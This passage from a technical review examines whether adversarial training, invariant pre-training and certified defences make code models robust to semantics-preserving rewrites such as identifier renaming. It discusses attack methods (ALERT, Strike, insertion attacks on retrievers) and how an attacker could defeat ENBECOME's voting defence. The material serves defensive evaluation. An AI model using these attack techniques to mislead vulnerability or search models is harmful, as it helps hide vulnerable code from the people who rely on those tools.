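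In clone detection, training only on renamed programs sometimes protected models better against renaming than training on Strike's examples, which include structural changes. CodeT5 scored 97.08% on programs altered by ITGen, a renaming attack, after training on examples from BeamAttack, another renaming attack, and 94.20% after training on Strike's. But training only on renamed programs prepared models less well for structural changes. Models trained on BeamAttack's examples averaged 75.06% on Strike's programs, while CodeGPT and CodeT5 scored 89.78% and 92.24% after training on Strike's examples.

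Vulnerability detection has only two possible answers, so guessing would get half of the altered programs right, and the robustness scores are less impressive than they look. Averaged over three models, training on ALERT's examples gave 50.84% on Strike's programs, about the same as guessing, while training on Strike's own examples gave 68.62%. The altered programs also stay the same after retraining, so these scores don't show how the retrained models would do against a new Strike attack.

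The source of the data is also in some doubt. Duan and colleagues say the functions come from Juliet, a suite of C test cases. However, the dataset has 27,318 functions, the same number as Devign, and CodeBERT's clean accuracy of 63.76% is identical to the figure in the original ALERT experiments on Devign.

### What a search adds

Strike's advantage over ALERT doesn't show that a search is necessary, because both attacks search. The advantage could come from Strike's wider range of rewrites. A fair control would add the same kinds of rewrite, chosen at random.

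Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested this on older models trained from scratch, keeping their training procedure the same but choosing the details of each transformation at random instead of with the gradient. Their five-step attack made every model much worse, but the models trained with the gradient search declined far less than the others. The benefit of a search looks smaller in contrastive pre-training, since CLAW's worst-case variants added only about one point to ContraCode's scores on Python summarisation.

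A worst-case search therefore seems to matter most when the attacker also searches. Randomly chosen rewrites can be enough to raise scores on unmodified programs and to protect against similar rewrites at test time. Neither Liu and colleagues nor He and colleagues tested their models against MHM or ALERT, so contrastive pre-training may offer much less protection against those attacks than its scores on rewritten programs suggest.

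The approaches also differ in how much compute they need. Invariant pre-training takes about 80 GPU-hours per model, but researchers can then fine-tune that model for many tasks with no more compute than usual. Strike needs about 1,500 queries to attack one function in vulnerability detection with CodeBERT, so attacking each of the 21,854 training functions once would take about 33 million queries. Gradient methods such as SPACE avoid these queries.

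No published experiment compares these approaches on the same pre-trained model with the same rewrites, data and computing budget. He et al. acknowledge that they didn't compare their method with fine-tuning on the same rewrites. *Fool Me If You Can* (2026), which tests models that compare compiled programs, also leaves a systematic study of adversarial training with such rewrites to future work. A decisive experiment would train the same encoder separately with random rewrites, worst-case rewrites and contrastive pre-training, repeat each with several seeds, and run a fresh attack on every resulting model.

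## Do the results hold for larger code models?

No published work appears to test SPACE or ClawSAT on a code model with billions of parameters. Research at that scale uses other methods, mostly without a worst-case search, with mixed results. Training on misspelt and reworded requests made code generators slightly worse on ordinary requests and barely better on altered ones. In vulnerability detection, training models to recognise what each statement does improved both clean and robust scores.

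### Prompting, fine-tuning and cost

CodeBERT has to be fine-tuned before it can detect vulnerabilities, but a large generative model, which learns to predict the next token, can attempt the task from written instructions alone. Using a model this way skips the fine-tuning stage, where it could have been trained on worst cases, and users of a commercial model usually can't change its weights anyway.

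Prompted models are still sensitive to identifier names. In *Vulnerable Code Search*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Pro to choose which of a set of candidate functions matched a description. Renaming identifiers in just two of the wrong candidates lowered accuracy by 14 to 22 percentage points in each of five programming languages. *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025) also found that the strongest models it tested were fragile under five kinds of rewrite. It argues that larger models and more training code will not solve the problem, but tests of existing models can't establish that.

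Fine-tuning also still outperforms prompting on some tasks. In *ConceptCoder*, Rahman, Tong and Le (2026) tested how well models detect four types of vulnerability in real code. With prompting alone, GPT-5.2 reached an F1 of 46.58 and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 48.57, while nine open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters averaged about 66 after ordinary fine-tuning. Newer models may do better with prompting.

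Fine-tuning all the weights of a large model is expensive. With a common optimiser it takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 112 gigabytes before it processes any text. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this by keeping each original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and training a small correction:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, and together they contain 131,072 weights, or 0.8% as many. *A Systematic Literature Review of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Large Code Models* (2025) notes that developers can merge the correction into the original weights after training, so the finished model runs no slower.

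LoRA saves memory, but it doesn't reduce the number of passes that adversarial training needs. SPACE with three passes per update would still take about three times as long as ordinary LoRA fine-tuning.

### When the output should change too

A vulnerability detector should give the same answer after a variable is renamed, but a code generator should often change its output. If a programmer has written most of the `total` function with `node` in place of `sum`, the model should finish it with `return node;`, because `sum` would be undefined.

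If $T$ is the renaming and $f$ the model, the two requirements are

$$\text{invariance: } f(T(x)) = f(x), \qquad \text{equivariance: } f(T(x)) = T(f(x)).$$

Adversarial training for a generator therefore has to rename the target $y$ along with the input:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{T}\, \ell\big(f_\theta(T(x)),\, T(y)\big)\Big]$$

*CodeFort* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) builds this distinction into its training. It calls a change context-sensitive if the correct completion must change too, as in renaming, and context-free if the original completion still works, as with a typo in a comment. It measures robustness by whether the completed program passes its tests, which applies to both kinds of change.

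Training a generator on altered programs has another drawback, which classifiers don't share. The model learns by predicting every token of the training text, so if that text contains typos and dead code, it learns to write them. Zhang and colleagues leave these tokens out of the loss, so the model still reads them but isn't trained to produce them. They also penalize differences between its predictions on the original and altered programs, but only for tokens that the two versions share.

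This training used randomly chosen changes, without a worst-case search. It raised the average pass rate of CodeGen models on altered problems from 14.79 to 21.74. The relative drop caused by syntax changes, which include renaming, shrank from 95.02% to 54.95%. Adding a contrastive loss of the kind used in ContraBERT had almost no effect, although a similar loss contributed to the gains that He and colleagues obtained with small encoders. Zhang and colleagues suggest that comparing one vector per program is too coarse for a model that must choose each token.

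Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, tested equivariance with a line of Python that swaps the names of two built-in functions:

```python
len, print = print, len
```

After this line, a program has to call `print` to get the length of a list. For 1,000 real functions, the researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the correctly swapped body and the usual one. Every model preferred the usual, incorrect body every time. In the OPT and GPT-3 families, larger models tended to prefer it more strongly. When chat models had to choose between the two versions, Anthropic's were right 10–18% of the time and OpenAI's, including GPT-4, were right less than 4% of the time. These models are now old, and the swap is much stranger than an ordinary renaming, but the experiment shows that size alone did not produce the right behaviour.

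An alternative is to build equivariance into the network. *Names Don't Matter* (2026) describes a transformer that processes the input in parallel streams, one for each interchangeable name. The streams share weights, and the network combines the streams by averaging, so renaming only changes their order. The paper proves that the output for a renamed input is always the original output with the same renaming applied. This guarantee doesn't depend on training, but it requires a different architecture from existing code models.

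### Training on perturbed requests

The broadest recent test of fine-tuning for robustness is *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (Liu, Foundjem and colleagues, 2026), which changes the request but not the code. It fine-tunes six base models separately on one ordinary dataset and 32 perturbed ones, producing 198 fine-tuned models. The base models have 1 to 7 billion parameters, and two of them are the same model, CodeLlama-7B, at different numerical precision.

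The ordinary dataset has 30,087 programming requests with answers. Liu and colleagues perturbed it with nine methods, including typos, case changes, synonyms, translation into another language and back, and tense changes. They applied these at random rather than searching for the wording that would mislead a model most. They did not perturb variable or function names, so the experiment doesn't test the kind of robustness that SPACE and ClawSAT are meant to improve.

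They tested the models on 161 Python problems from HumanEval and 427 from MBPP, two standard benchmarks that check generated code by running it. The main score, pass@1, is the share of problems that a model solves with a single answer. Relative degradation is the share of this score that the model loses when the requests are perturbed:

$$\text{relative degradation} = \frac{\text{pass@1}_{\text{original}} - \text{pass@1}_{\text{perturbed}}}{\text{pass@1}_{\text{original}}}$$

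Liu and colleagues report that training on perturbed requests usually lowers relative degradation by about 4–6% and pass@1 by 1–3% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. These figures appear to be percentage points. The table shows HumanEval scores on the original requests, then on requests with a mixture of perturbations.

| Model | No fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Perturbed fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
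| StarCoderBase-1B | 15.3 / 3.0 | 21.3 / 17.9 | 20.2 / 17.7 |
| StarCoderBase-3B | 20.2 / 3.1 | 25.3 / 23.6 | 24.3 / 23.8 |
| CodeGen-2B | 14.3 / 4.7 | 13.8 / 14.3 | 14.2 / 14.7 |
| CodeLlama-7B, 32-bit | 28.7 / 3.2 | 35.4 / 25.4 | 33.0 / 29.3 |
| CodeLlama-7B, 16-bit | 28.6 / 3.1 | 37.9 / 31.3 | 37.5 / 33.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 49.4 / 20.2 | 51.5 / 45.2 | 50.0 / 42.4 |

Most of the robustness gain came from fine-tuning in general, not from the perturbed data. Average relative degradation fell from 78.2% to 12.8% after fine-tuning on ordinary data and to 8.2% after fine-tuning on perturbed data, so ordinary data achieved 93% of the reduction seen with perturbed data. The base models may have failed on perturbed requests mainly because they had never learned to follow instructions.

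The benefit of perturbed data also looks smaller in the average scores than in relative degradation. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning with perturbed data lowered the average score by 1.0 point on the original requests and raised it by 0.5 points on the perturbed ones. One HumanEval problem is worth 0.6 points, so both differences are tiny. Relative degradation can be misleading. For StarCoderBase-1B, it improved from 16.0% to 12.4%, even though the model solved fewer problems of both kinds. Only CodeGen-2B improved on both, by 0.4 points each, while DeepSeek-Coder got worse on both. The 32-bit CodeLlama showed the clearest trade-off, losing 2.4 points on original requests and gaining 3.9 on perturbed ones.

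Liu and colleagues also varied the share of perturbed requests in the training data and found that 50–70% best balanced robustness with performance on original requests. At 70%, the 32-bit CodeLlama's relative degradation was about 20% lower than with ordinary data, and it scored only slightly lower on original requests. Higher shares lowered those scores further. The 50–70% range is similar to ClawSAT's even split between clean and adversarial passes. However, the results did not change smoothly with the share, and the best share differed between models.

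With 60% of the requests perturbed, doubling the size of the training set lowered relative degradation by a further 25–35% in four of the six models without hurting their scores on original requests. Tripling it brought little additional improvement. The effect of model size is harder to judge, because Liu and colleagues used LoRA for the models with 2 billion or more parameters and full fine-tuning for the two smaller ones.

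### Fine-tuning a search model against renaming

Wang, Huang and colleagues did train against deliberately chosen renamings, in code search. Their attack renames identifiers in an irrelevant function so that the search model ranks it highly for a given query. As a defense, they fine-tuned CodeT5+ to separate queries from these altered functions. They trained one version only on these examples and another on ordinary search data as well.

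This experiment tests whether mixing in ordinary data is enough to preserve both accuracy and robustness. CodeT5+ has only 110 million parameters, so the experiment doesn't show how adversarial training works in a large model. The last two columns show how much the attack raised the cosine similarity between the query and the irrelevant function, multiplied by 100.

| Fine-tuning | Mean reciprocal rank × 100 | Correct function in top five | Attack built on the original model | Attack built on the model itself |
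|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 88.0% | +39.9 | +39.9 |
| Adversarial examples only | 34.1 | 42.6% | −22.7 | +7.1 |
| Adversarial and ordinary examples | 72.3 | 89.4% | +4.0 | +34.7 |

Training on adversarial examples alone made the model robust but cut search quality by more than half. Every wrong answer in that training had names chosen to match the query, so the model may have learned to give a low rank to any function that shares words with the query, as many correct answers do.

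The mixed version kept its search quality and looked robust against the old attack, but a fresh attack was almost as effective as before fine-tuning. In the original model, correct functions were on average about 34 points more similar to the query than irrelevant ones, so a rise of 34.7 points in an irrelevant function's similarity would close that gap.

ClawSAT also mixes clean and adversarial programs in training, but it attacks the current model again in each adversarial pass. Wang and colleagues don't describe doing this, and training on a fixed set of adversarial examples might explain why their mixed model failed. But if both versions used the same adversarial examples, this can't be the whole explanation, because the version trained only on those examples resisted the fresh attack.

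### Teaching a model what each statement does

ConceptCoder, the method introduced by Rahman and colleagues, improved both clean and robust scores without any adversarial training. It gives the model extra labels during fine-tuning. A static analysis tool, which examines code without running it, marks each statement with any of seven concepts that apply:

| Concept | Example |
|---|---|
| Null assignment | `p = NULL` |
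| Null check | `if (p == NULL)` |
| Pointer dereference | `p->dims = 2` |
| Memory allocation | `p = malloc(n)` |
| Buffer access | `p[len] += 1` |
| Bounds check | `if (i <= strlen(p))` |
| Memory release | `free(p)` |

The model learns to predict these concepts for every statement, and a classifier uses the predictions to decide whether the function is vulnerable. Training minimises a weighted sum of the errors on the two tasks. Renaming `p` doesn't change any of the labels, so training on them encourages the model to use evidence that an attacker can't alter by renaming variables.

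Rahman and colleagues tested robustness by renaming variables and inserting function calls as dead code. They chose names and calls that had appeared only in the opposite class of the training data, so a vulnerable function received names that the model had seen only in safe functions. This is harsher than random renaming, but it doesn't search for each model's worst case. The table gives F1 after ordinary fine-tuning, then with ConceptCoder.

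| Model | Clean programs | Transformed programs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 65.15 → 73.44 | 11.91 → 27.09 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 69.01 → 74.76 | 17.29 → 25.36 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 65.15 → 72.10 | 6.23 → 13.00 |
| StarCoder2-7B | 65.95 → 72.69 | 15.25 → 18.02 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66.87 → 71.35 | 19.98 → 31.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.40 → 72.33 | 28.40 → 32.27 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 66.05 → 72.86 | 30.16 → 32.63 |
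| Magicoder-7B | 62.23 → 72.75 | 24.66 → 38.52 |
| CodeGemma-7B | 65.35 → 70.07 | 11.19 → 18.06 |

Both scores rose for all nine models, by an average of 6.4 points on clean programs and 8.0 on transformed ones. This fits the earlier argument that a model can become more robust without losing accuracy if it gets better at reading structure. But the models are still far from robust, with an average F1 of 26 on transformed programs. *ConceptCoder* doesn't specify in its main text which of two test sets the researchers transformed, so the exact drop from clean to transformed programs is uncertain.

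After ordinary fine-tuning, the larger model in each of the Qwen, StarCoder and Llama pairs scored slightly higher on transformed programs than the smaller one, by 5 to 9 points. With ConceptCoder, this advantage shrank for StarCoder and Llama and reversed for Qwen. Even the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models lost more than half of their clean score in most cases, so larger models still rely on names after ordinary fine-tuning.

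Rahman and colleagues also replaced the seven concepts with labels that have little to do with vulnerabilities, such as loop headers and constant assignments. Average clean F1 was 70.8 with these labels, compared with 66.1 after ordinary fine-tuning and 72.5 with the original concepts. About three quarters of the gain in clean F1 therefore came from learning to classify statements, whatever the labels, and the rest from choosing concepts relevant to security.

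### Could SPACE or ClawSAT work at this scale?

SPACE and ClawSAT were both tested on small models. CodeLlama-7B is more than 50 times the size of the encoders that Li, Wu and Zhao used to test SPACE. For larger models, "adversarial training" often means something simpler. For example, *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* uses the term for adding disguised malicious code to the training data.

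Other recent methods don't use adversarial training. *CREME* (2025) edits a small subset of a model's weights so that the model responds to a perturbed request as it does to the original. Each edit uses a single pair of requests. *SemRep* (2026) trains a generative model on semantics-preserving transformations and tests it on code editing with altered comments, syntax and formatting.

Nobody seems to have tried SPACE on a large model, and the computation it requires doesn't fully explain why. LoRA already sends gradients back through the whole network to train the corrections in its first layers. Computing gradients for the identifier embeddings as well would add little, so most of the extra computation would come from SPACE's three passes per update.

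Using SPACE for code generation would require deciding what the model should write when a perturbed vector doesn't correspond to any name. The original name would still be the obvious target if the shifts were as small as those used for CodeBERT. Larger shifts might protect better against real renamings but would leave no clear correct output to train on. This problem doesn't arise for vulnerability detection, and the nine models that Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned would be a natural place to start.

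## How far can the measured robustness be trusted?

Measured robust accuracy is an upper estimate, because a program counts as robust if the attack finds no rewrite that fools the model, even if an untried rewrite would fool it.

A larger search can make a big difference, at least for English text. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) attacked a retriever, a model that finds passages relevant to a search query. Their attack makes small edits to an irrelevant passage, such as swapping letters or deleting words, until the passage ranks first. They ran the attack with a smaller and a larger search.

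| Retriever | Success rate, up to about 8,000 candidates | Success rate, up to about 131,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.16% | 99.66% |
| Trained against such edits | 9.28% | 78.01% |

The training cut successful attacks by seven eighths when measured with the smaller search, but only by about a fifth with the larger one. Even at a milder setting, though, it raised the average number of edits an attack needed from 63 to 161, so that number is worth reporting alongside the success rate.

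### Fixed tests, fresh attacks and adapted attacks

Li, Wu and Zhao's study of code search and He and colleagues' study of invariant pre-training both tested every model on the same fixed set of rewritten programs. Such a test measures how well a model handles variation in code, but not how well it resists attack.

A fresh attack repeats the search for adversarial examples on each trained model. This can reverse the conclusion about robustness, as it did for the code search model that Wang, Huang and colleagues trained on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial examples.

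In an adapted attack, the attacker knows how the defence works and tailors the attack to get around it. SPACE and ClawSAT change only the model's weights, so a fresh attack that uses the new model's gradients is close to an adapted one. The distinction matters more when a defence adds something at test time, such as a filter, random noise or a vote.

Research on images has shown how misleading the weaker tests can be. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from papers at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Each paper claimed that its defence worked even against an attacker who knew the model and the defence. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that adversarial examples still existed but attackers could no longer find them by following the gradient.

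Athalye and colleagues fully defeated six of the seven defences and partly defeated the other, without making larger changes to the images than the original papers allowed. Some defences cleaned up each image with a step that has no usable gradient. Against these, the attack ran the step normally but computed the gradient as if the step left the image unchanged, which works because the cleaned image is close to the original. Other defences changed the image or the network at random, so the attack averaged the gradient over many random draws. Four of the defences fell to 0% accuracy when tested alone. The best-known form of adversarial training, which did not obfuscate gradients, kept 47%.

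They also listed warning signs of a weak evaluation, such as random search finding adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack misses, or the success rate failing to rise when larger changes are allowed. However, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can show none of these signs and still owe its apparent robustness to obfuscated gradients.

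MHM and ALERT use the model's confidence instead of gradients, but noise like MARVEL's could similarly keep them from finding names that would still fool the model.

### Does protection against one change carry over to another?

Tamber and colleagues also tested whether training against one kind of attack protects against others. The table shows their results for a reranker, a model that reorders the passages a retriever finds. The first two attacks edit an irrelevant passage until it ranks first. The third inserts an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage and succeeds if the passage's score rises. The fourth pastes the query into an irrelevant passage and succeeds if that passage ranks first. The last column shows a standard measure of ranking quality on ordinary text (higher is better).

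| Trained against | Random edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Inserted sentence | Inserted query | Ranking quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.2% | 97.9% | 21.1% | 3.08% | 61.5 |
| Random edits | 75.6% | 95.2% | 23.0% | 3.05% | 62.1 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 85.2% | 88.3% | 21.8% | 2.96% | 61.5 |
| Perturbed embeddings | 91.1% | 97.6% | 20.1% | 3.29% | 62.2 |
| Insertions | 96.2% | 100% | 0.20% | 0.03% | 61.9 |
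| All four | 80.8% | 94.5% | 0.32% | 0.03% | 62.4 |

Training against edits or swaps barely affected the insertion attacks. Training against insertions almost eliminated the insertion attacks but made the others slightly more successful. Perturbing embeddings, the closest match to SPACE, improved ranking quality but gave little protection against any of the attacks. However, insertion training did help reward models, which rate chatbots' answers, resist edits.

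The 18 retrievers, rerankers and reward models that Tamber and colleagues trained at medium strength lost little or no average quality, scoring between 0.6 points below and 1.1 points above the ordinary model. A model can therefore improve on ordinary inputs and against one attack while staying as vulnerable as before to another.

Dead code is the nearest equivalent in code of an inserted sentence. Protection seems to carry over to other attacks somewhat better in code, since SPACE also reduced the success of CODA's structural attack, and training on Strike's varied rewrites helped against other attacks. Invariant pre-training has been tested only on new combinations of the rewrites it was trained on, and He et al. limit their claim to that family of rewrites.

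### Do the rewrites preserve behaviour?

A rewrite that changes what a program does can make the original label wrong. In invariant pre-training, this can happen when `x += e` becomes `x = x + e` in a Python program that uses lists. Here is a function that adds an option to a list:

```python
def add_flag(options):
    options += ["--verbose"]

flags = ["--fast"]
add_flag(flags)
print(flags)    # ['--fast', '--verbose']
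```

Inside the function, `options` refers to the same list as `flags`, and `+=` changes that list in place. The rewritten version behaves differently:

```python
def add_flag(options):
    options = options + ["--verbose"]

flags = ["--fast"]
add_flag(flags)
print(flags)    # ['--fast']
```

Now only `options` refers to the longer list, which is discarded when the function returns, so the function has no effect. The rewrite has introduced a bug, so a defect detector would be right to change its answer. In other programs the rewrite causes a crash, because Python lets `+=` add a tuple to a list but raises an error for `+`.

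In C and C++, He and colleagues' software checks that the variable is a number before it applies this rewrite. Python programs don't have to declare types, so the software rewrites every such assignment in them. He and colleagues argue that numbers dominate in the competition programs they use. That argument covers their test data, but they pre-trained on functions from GitHub, where lists and other objects may be more common. They expect few programs to be affected but haven't measured how many.

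Competition programs usually read input and print output, so researchers could run each one before and after rewriting and discard any whose output changes. Functions taken from large projects are harder to run on their own, but a compiler can at least catch invalid rewrites.

There is little evidence on whether programmers find rewritten code natural. In the ALERT study, only four people rated the new names. Asgari and colleagues reviewed 45 papers and say future work still needs to measure naturalness, readability and the share of rewritten programs that compile. Some published examples look odd. One attack that Han and colleagues use as an illustration renames the parameters `nbits` and `inverse` to `mp3` and `CPUArchState`.

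How much a model's failures on strange names matter depends on what the model is for. Someone trying to hide a vulnerability can use such names if no person will read the code. A tool that checks colleagues' code will rarely encounter them, so its failures on them are a poor measure of its everyday reliability.

### What wrong labels do to small gains

He and colleagues chose not to use Devign because they had serious concerns about its labels. They also rejected BigCloneBench because of contamination and poor labels, citing Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul, who call the dataset harmful for machine learning. Han and colleagues tested clone detection on BigCloneBench, which contains pairs of Java functions marked as clones or not.

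Suppose that a share $e$ of the labels in a two-class test set is wrong, and that these errors are unrelated to the model's own. A model with true accuracy $a$ then has a measured accuracy of

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + (1-2e)\,a.$$

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a measured accuracy of 64% means a true accuracy of 67.5%. A true gain of 2.6 points would be measured as 2.1, close to SPACE's measured gain with GraphCodeBERT on Devign. Random label errors therefore hide part of a gain, but on average they don't create one.

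Label errors that follow a pattern are a bigger problem, because a model can learn to repeat them. If 10% of labels were wrong, about 270 of Devign's 2,700 test functions would be mislabelled. SPACE's gain with GraphCodeBERT is about 56 functions, so all of it could come from agreeing with more of the wrong labels.

If 10% of the labels in a clone detection dataset were wrong, a model that agreed with 97% of all the labels would have to repeat at least 70% of the errors, because it disagrees with only 3% of the labels. SPACE's gain of a third of a point on this task in Han and colleagues' experiments is therefore weak evidence of better real accuracy unless the labels are extremely reliable.

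Wrong labels also distort robustness scores. If the model's answer matches a wrong label and an attack changes that answer, the new answer is correct, but the attack counts as a success. Adversarial training makes this worse by teaching the model to keep the wrong answer on every version of a mislabelled program.

POJ104 and CodeNet largely avoid this problem because their labels record which programming problem each program was written to solve. But competition programs don't represent industrial code well, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

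### Can a proof replace the attack?

Certification aims to give a lower estimate of robust accuracy to complement the upper estimate from attacks. A certificate for a program guarantees that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's answer. Han and colleagues say that ENBECOME, their voting defence, is the first method to provide such guarantees for code models.

ENBECOME might rename `env` to `enQv` in one copy of a program and to `nv` in another, making the same edit at every occurrence within a copy. Voting across 100 such copies is a form of randomised smoothing, which replaces a model's answer on one input with its most common answer on many nearby inputs.

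The certificate depends on how clear the vote is. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives the correct label on a random copy. The 100 votes provide a lower limit $\underline{p}$ and an upper limit $\overline{p}$ for this probability. If the program has $h$ identifiers, each copy leaves $k$ of them visible, and the attacker renames $r$, then the chance that a copy shows at least one of the attacker's names is

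$$\beta = 1 - \binom{h-r}{k}\bigg/\binom{h}{k}.$$

The method certifies the program against $r$ renamings if $\underline{p} - \beta\,\overline{p} > \tfrac12$, because the correct label would then keep its majority even if the model misclassified every copy that showed a new name.

If a function has ten identifiers and one stays visible in each copy, the chance of seeing a changed name is $r/10$. If all 100 copies receive the correct label, $\underline{p}$ is about 0.933 and $\overline{p}$ is almost 1. The condition becomes $0.933 - r/10 > 0.5$, so the certificate covers up to four renamed identifiers.

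Han and colleagues report an average certified radius of 1.63 identifiers in defect detection, where functions have 6.55 identifiers on average, and 2.39 out of 8.20 in clone detection. ALERT can change far more, since it may rename every variable. The certificate also doesn't cover dead code or rewritten loops. It would be more useful to report, for each number of renamings, the share of all test programs that the model classifies correctly with a certificate covering at least that many.

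The proof also has a gap, because it treats the edited identifiers as if they were masked. Masking would make copies of the original and attacked programs identical whenever all the attacker's names were hidden, but ENBECOME only edits characters. If an attacker renames `nbits` to `mp3`, a copy of the original might contain `nbts` while a copy of the attacked program contains `m3`, and the model could treat them differently. The published guarantee therefore doesn't hold for the method that Han and colleagues tested.

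Replacing the chosen names with a fixed placeholder would close this gap, though it might lower accuracy. The proof also multiplies two probabilities as if they were independent. Using $\beta$ instead of $\beta\,\overline{p}$ would fix that and make little difference when the vote is nearly unanimous.

Without the guarantee, the case for ENBECOME rests on its results against attacks. These are the defect detection results without and then with ENBECOME:

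| Model | Clean accuracy | ALERT success rate |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 61.86% → 62.15% | 46.80% → 8.74% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 64.31% → 63.10% | 79.11% → 25.46% |
| CodeT5 | 64.20% → 63.61% | 77.88% → 13.32% |
| StarCoder | 50.14% → 49.01% | 86.54% → 30.04% |
| CodeLlama | 48.16% → 45.75% | 68.74% → 28.65% |

CodeBERT's accuracy rose by 0.29 points, although the abstract describes the change as a drop of 0.29%. Accuracy fell by 0.6 to 2.4 points for the other four models, so ENBECOME usually lowers accuracy slightly. StarCoder and CodeLlama did no better than guessing even before the defence, so their results are hard to interpret.

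The low attack success rates may also overstate ENBECOME's robustness. The defense relies on the observation that small random edits usually spoil an adversarial name, which is likely when the attacker tuned the name to mislead the undefended model. An attacker who knew about the vote could score each candidate name by how many edited copies the model gets wrong, much as Athalye and colleagues averaged over random draws. Han and colleagues report no attack of this kind.

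ENBECOME needs no training, but it is slow to classify each function and has to make new copies for it. Making the copies for 1,000 functions took 1,328 seconds. SPACE needed 2,240 seconds of training once, so with classification time included, it takes less total time than ENBECOME after about 1,100 functions.

### Tests for a claim of joint improvement

Some of these tests follow recommendations by Asgari and colleagues, who call for confidence intervals, significance tests and reports of how many queries each attack uses. A convincing claim that a method improves both accuracy and robustness should pass all of them:

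- The method beats ordinary fine-tuning on both clean and robust accuracy over the whole test set, when both have equal training time, equal tuning and several random seeds.
- The gain in robust accuracy survives a fresh attack on every model, with a search large enough that further queries barely raise the success rate.
- It also survives an attack designed by someone who knows the defence.
- The model becomes more robust to at least one kind of rewrite that its training did not include.
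- The rewritten programs compile and, where researchers can run them, produce the same output as the originals.
- The gain in clean accuracy remains after people who don't know which model gave which answer recheck the labels of the programs on which the two models disagree.
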